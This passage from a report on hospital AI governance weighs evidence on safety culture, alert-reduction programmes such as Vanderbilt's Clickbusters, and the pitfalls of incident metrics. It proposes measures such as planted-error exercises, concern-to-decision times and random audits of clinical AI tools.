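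In one study covered by the review by Vikan and colleagues, researchers examined 9,821 charts from 62 emergency and acute-care units in the United States. In units with better safety climate scores, staff intercepted 79% more near misses (95% confidence interval 6% to 203%), but preventable adverse events were not measurably less common. Staff in those units may have caught a larger share of errors, or they may have had more errors to catch. Hospital staff could likewise override an AI tool more often without any fall in patient injuries.

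Higher safety culture scores can even accompany more adverse events. Farup (2015), in *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?*, compared two medical departments in Norway using a survey of 185 staff and a review of 272 patient records. The department with the lower culture scores had fewer adverse events. Two departments are far too few to show that a poor culture is safer, but the result is a reason not to treat a survey score as a measure of how safe patients are.

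Evidence on psychological safety is thinner. Augusto, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety and Patient Safety*, reviewed 25 sources, 14 of them quantitative studies that mostly surveyed people at a single point in time. They suggest that good managers may get nurses to speak up and report incidents by making them feel psychologically safe. But a single survey cannot show whether the feeling of safety came first, since staff may feel safe because their ward has had few serious incidents.

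The other common weakness is a lack of data on patient outcomes. *Associations of psychological safety and perceptions of organizational environment among healthcare workers* (Koike, Imamura and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 685 of the 1,700 employees of a Japanese university hospital. People who felt able to bring up problems also rated the quality of care more highly, but the study did not look at what happened to any patients. The survey of emergency nurses in Shanghai did concern an AI tool, but it did not measure patient outcomes either.

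A healthy culture may not change how staff treat a computer's output, and a hospital would need to know that it does before applying this research to AI. A nurse who would readily correct a consultant may never think to question a number on a screen, and staff who trust their hospital may also trust its tools, as many of the doctors at the Singapore clinic did.

### Programmes that removed computer alerts

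Hospitals reviewed software long before they had AI committees. Most electronic health record systems contain hundreds of alerts that follow fixed rules, such as a reminder to offer a flu vaccine, and many have become useless by the time someone reviews them.

Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee examined alerts in two three-month rounds of a programme called Clickbusters. According to Vanderbilt Health, they reviewed 84 alerts and turned them off or changed them where necessary, which cut the weekly number of alerts by 71,227, or more than 15%. One alert was for a cardiac rehabilitation programme that no longer existed. Others suggested flu vaccines while the patient was under anaesthetic.

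This is fairly good evidence that a review can find and remove bad software. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* adds some support from the same hospital. It used a computer analysis of how staff responded to alerts in 2019 to suggest better rules, and experts accepted enough of the suggestions to eliminate 9.3% of alerts. Staff had already reached some of the same conclusions in manual reviews carried out after those alerts, so they were not simply switching off whatever annoyed them.

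The Vanderbilt figures are counts of alerts, though, and a hospital could eliminate alerts by switching them all off. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes a children's hospital, also in Tennessee, that reduced its interruptive warnings about drug interactions by 40%. To judge whether this made children safer, one would also need to know how many dangerous combinations doctors prescribed before and after the change, and whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining warnings.

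Changes to alerts can also backfire. In *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*, a hospital redesigned an alert and the number of times it fired rose from 12,872 a week to 42,527. Each patient now triggered it about five times instead of once. An alert at the side of the screen may bother people less than a pop-up does, so staff's workload may not have risen as sharply as the number of firings. But staff followed the alert's link no more often than before, at 0.67 clicks per patient, and the hospital knew this only because somebody compared the figures.

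Reviewing an AI tool is harder than reviewing a rule. Anyone who reads the flu vaccine rule can see that it doesn't exclude patients in surgery, but reviewers would need outcome data, not just the code, to see which patients a sepsis model misses. An AI committee would also need the freedom to change its tools to repeat Vanderbilt's success. Vanderbilt's staff could rewrite their own alerts, whereas a hospital often has to ask a vendor to change a model.

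The lesson about involving users should carry over more easily. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston said of the sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." One clinician's opinion does not prove that the flag is useless, but a committee could check the claim against the records in an afternoon.

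### Why ordinary safety figures can mislead

A hospital that sets up a committee may well see AI-related incident reports rise, even if fewer errors reach patients. Suppose 50 wrong outputs reach patients in a year and staff report five of them. The hospital then improves its form and its governance, and the next year 30 wrong outputs reach patients and staff report 12. Reports have more than doubled while errors have dropped by 40%. One of the studies covered by Vikan and colleagues found that units with better management support had more reported patient falls, plausibly because staff were more willing to report them.

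Comparisons between hospitals are also hard to interpret, because hospitals with money, stable staff and good managers are more likely to run a proper AI committee, and their patients would probably do better even without one. Statistical adjustment can remove only measured differences. It would be better to have a group of hospitals introduce the same governance programme in random order, and compare those that have started with those still waiting. The VHA could have done this with its surgical training, but it scheduled hospitals by readiness because its first aim was to get the training running.

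Severe events are also too rare for one hospital to learn much from them. Suppose, for illustration, that AI tools contribute to one severe injury in every 10,000 admissions. A hospital with 12,000 admissions a year would expect about one such injury a year. To have an 80% chance of showing that new governance had halved the rate, it would need 38 years of data from before the change, covering about 46 injuries, and another 38 years from after it. A hundred hospitals of that size, half with the new governance and half without, might get an answer in a year, or somewhat longer if their injury rates differ a lot for other reasons. The VHA study used more than 100 hospitals even though surgical deaths are far more common than the injuries in this example.

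Culture surveys avoid the problem of small numbers because all staff can answer, but they measure perception. *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital* (Liston, O'Connor and Ward, 2023) compared a survey with staff incident reports and a chart review in one Dublin intensive care unit. Of the 101 staff who completed the survey, 98% rated patient safety as good or better. Staff of the 26-bed unit reported 11 adverse events in February 2022, one of which was an injury to a colleague. Reviewers then read the charts of ten patients who were in the unit during two weeks of that month and found 16 adverse events.

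Most of those 16 caused temporary harm, so the staff may have regarded them as a normal part of intensive care. In the same survey, staff were much less likely than those in an international database to say that colleagues speak up when someone senior does something unsafe. The overall rating did not show this, so a hospital that wants to know whether staff challenge unsafe practice should look at the answers to that question before taking reassurance from the 98%.

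Incident reports also tend to miss cases where an AI tool failed to raise an alert. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, recommends that investigators find out, for every adverse event involving an omission, whether an AI tool was active at the time.

### What a hospital can measure now

While direct evidence on patient safety is missing, a hospital can still check whether its arrangements work as intended. *MDEF-AI* argues for judging governance by the conditions it creates in practice as well as by its written policies. Three measures are cheap enough for most hospitals, although none of them measures patient safety.

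**Share of planted errors caught.** Staff review AI outputs, some containing deliberate errors, in a training copy of the EHR, because nobody should plant errors in a real patient's record. If staff catch 24 of 40 errors, the rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 75%. To show reliably that training had raised the rate from 60% to 80%, the hospital would need about 80 planted errors before training and another 80 after. The set must also include correct outputs, because a nurse who rejected everything would catch 100% of the errors.

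People are more alert when they know they are being tested, as the doctors in the London intensive-care simulation knew, so the result is probably higher than the rate on the ward. The result is more useful for comparing wards or shifts, or for finding the kinds of error that almost nobody notices.

The hospital can test its monitoring in the same way. The technical owner takes a copy of last month's data, deletes a blood test or shifts the scores, and runs it through the monitoring system without warning the person who reads the results. If nobody reports the problem within a week, the hospital's monthly checks might also miss a real fault. Of the measures on the list, this one comes closest to showing how long a failing tool would go undetected.

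**The time from first concern to decision** is measured from when anyone first raises a doubt, whether in an incident report, a call to the on-call lead or an email to the tool owner. It ends when somebody with authority records a decision, even if that decision is to leave the tool alone. Measuring from the committee's formal review would leave out any weeks the concern spent in an inbox.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* shows how quickly a team can respond to a problem. In a trial of a health app, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another part of the system had sent some participants blank schedules. The team fixed the problem by the next business day and recorded who had been affected. Monitoring one algorithm in a trial is easier than monitoring 100 in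 a hospital, but a hospital could aim for the same speed with its highest-risk tools.

Figures on how quickly a hospital responds to staff concerns should include the concerns that are still open. Suppose staff raise ten concerns, the committee decides eight of them in a median of nine days, and the other two are still open after four months. A report on closed cases alone would give a median of nine days and leave out the two longest delays. The hospital should also reread a few of the fastest decisions, since the easiest way to shorten response times is to close concerns without investigating them.

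**The share of tools reviewed on schedule** is the simplest measure to count and the easiest to misread. A hospital that has reviewed 48 of its 60 tools on time scores 80%, but the 12 late ones might include the sepsis alert and the tool that suggests insulin doses, so high-risk tools need a separate figure. Any tool found outside the inventory should count as late, because nobody has reviewed it.

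The hospital should also record what each review led to. If 60 reviews in a row change nothing, the tools may all be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving them without checking. To help find out which, the hospital could slip in a file with a known fault, such as a positive predictive value (PPV) below the agreed limit, and see whether the reviewers notice it.

A random audit can check all three measures against what happens to patients. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the images the software classifies as normal, because adverse event reports alone would probably be insufficient. Such an audit finds errors even if no one on the ward noticed them, so the error rate it measures does not rise just because staff have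 become better at reporting.

Hospitals could also produce some of the missing evidence by randomizing how they introduce parts of their governance. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* shows that randomized tests can be quick. Nurses had complained that a flu vaccine order seemed outside their role, so the researchers reworded the alert to say that nurses could place the order themselves and randomly assigned patients to the old or new version. Within five weeks, they found that the new wording made a negligible difference to how often the alert fired, and they went back to look for a better fix.

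A hospital with 20 wards could test staff challenge in a similar way. It could give ten randomly chosen wards training on each tool's known failures and a guaranteed answer to every concern within three days, then start the other ten six months later. Comparing how many planted errors each group caught and how many wrong outputs random audits found would show whether the programme changed what staff do. Many hospitals would have to run the same trial and pool their results to learn whether it also prevented injuries.
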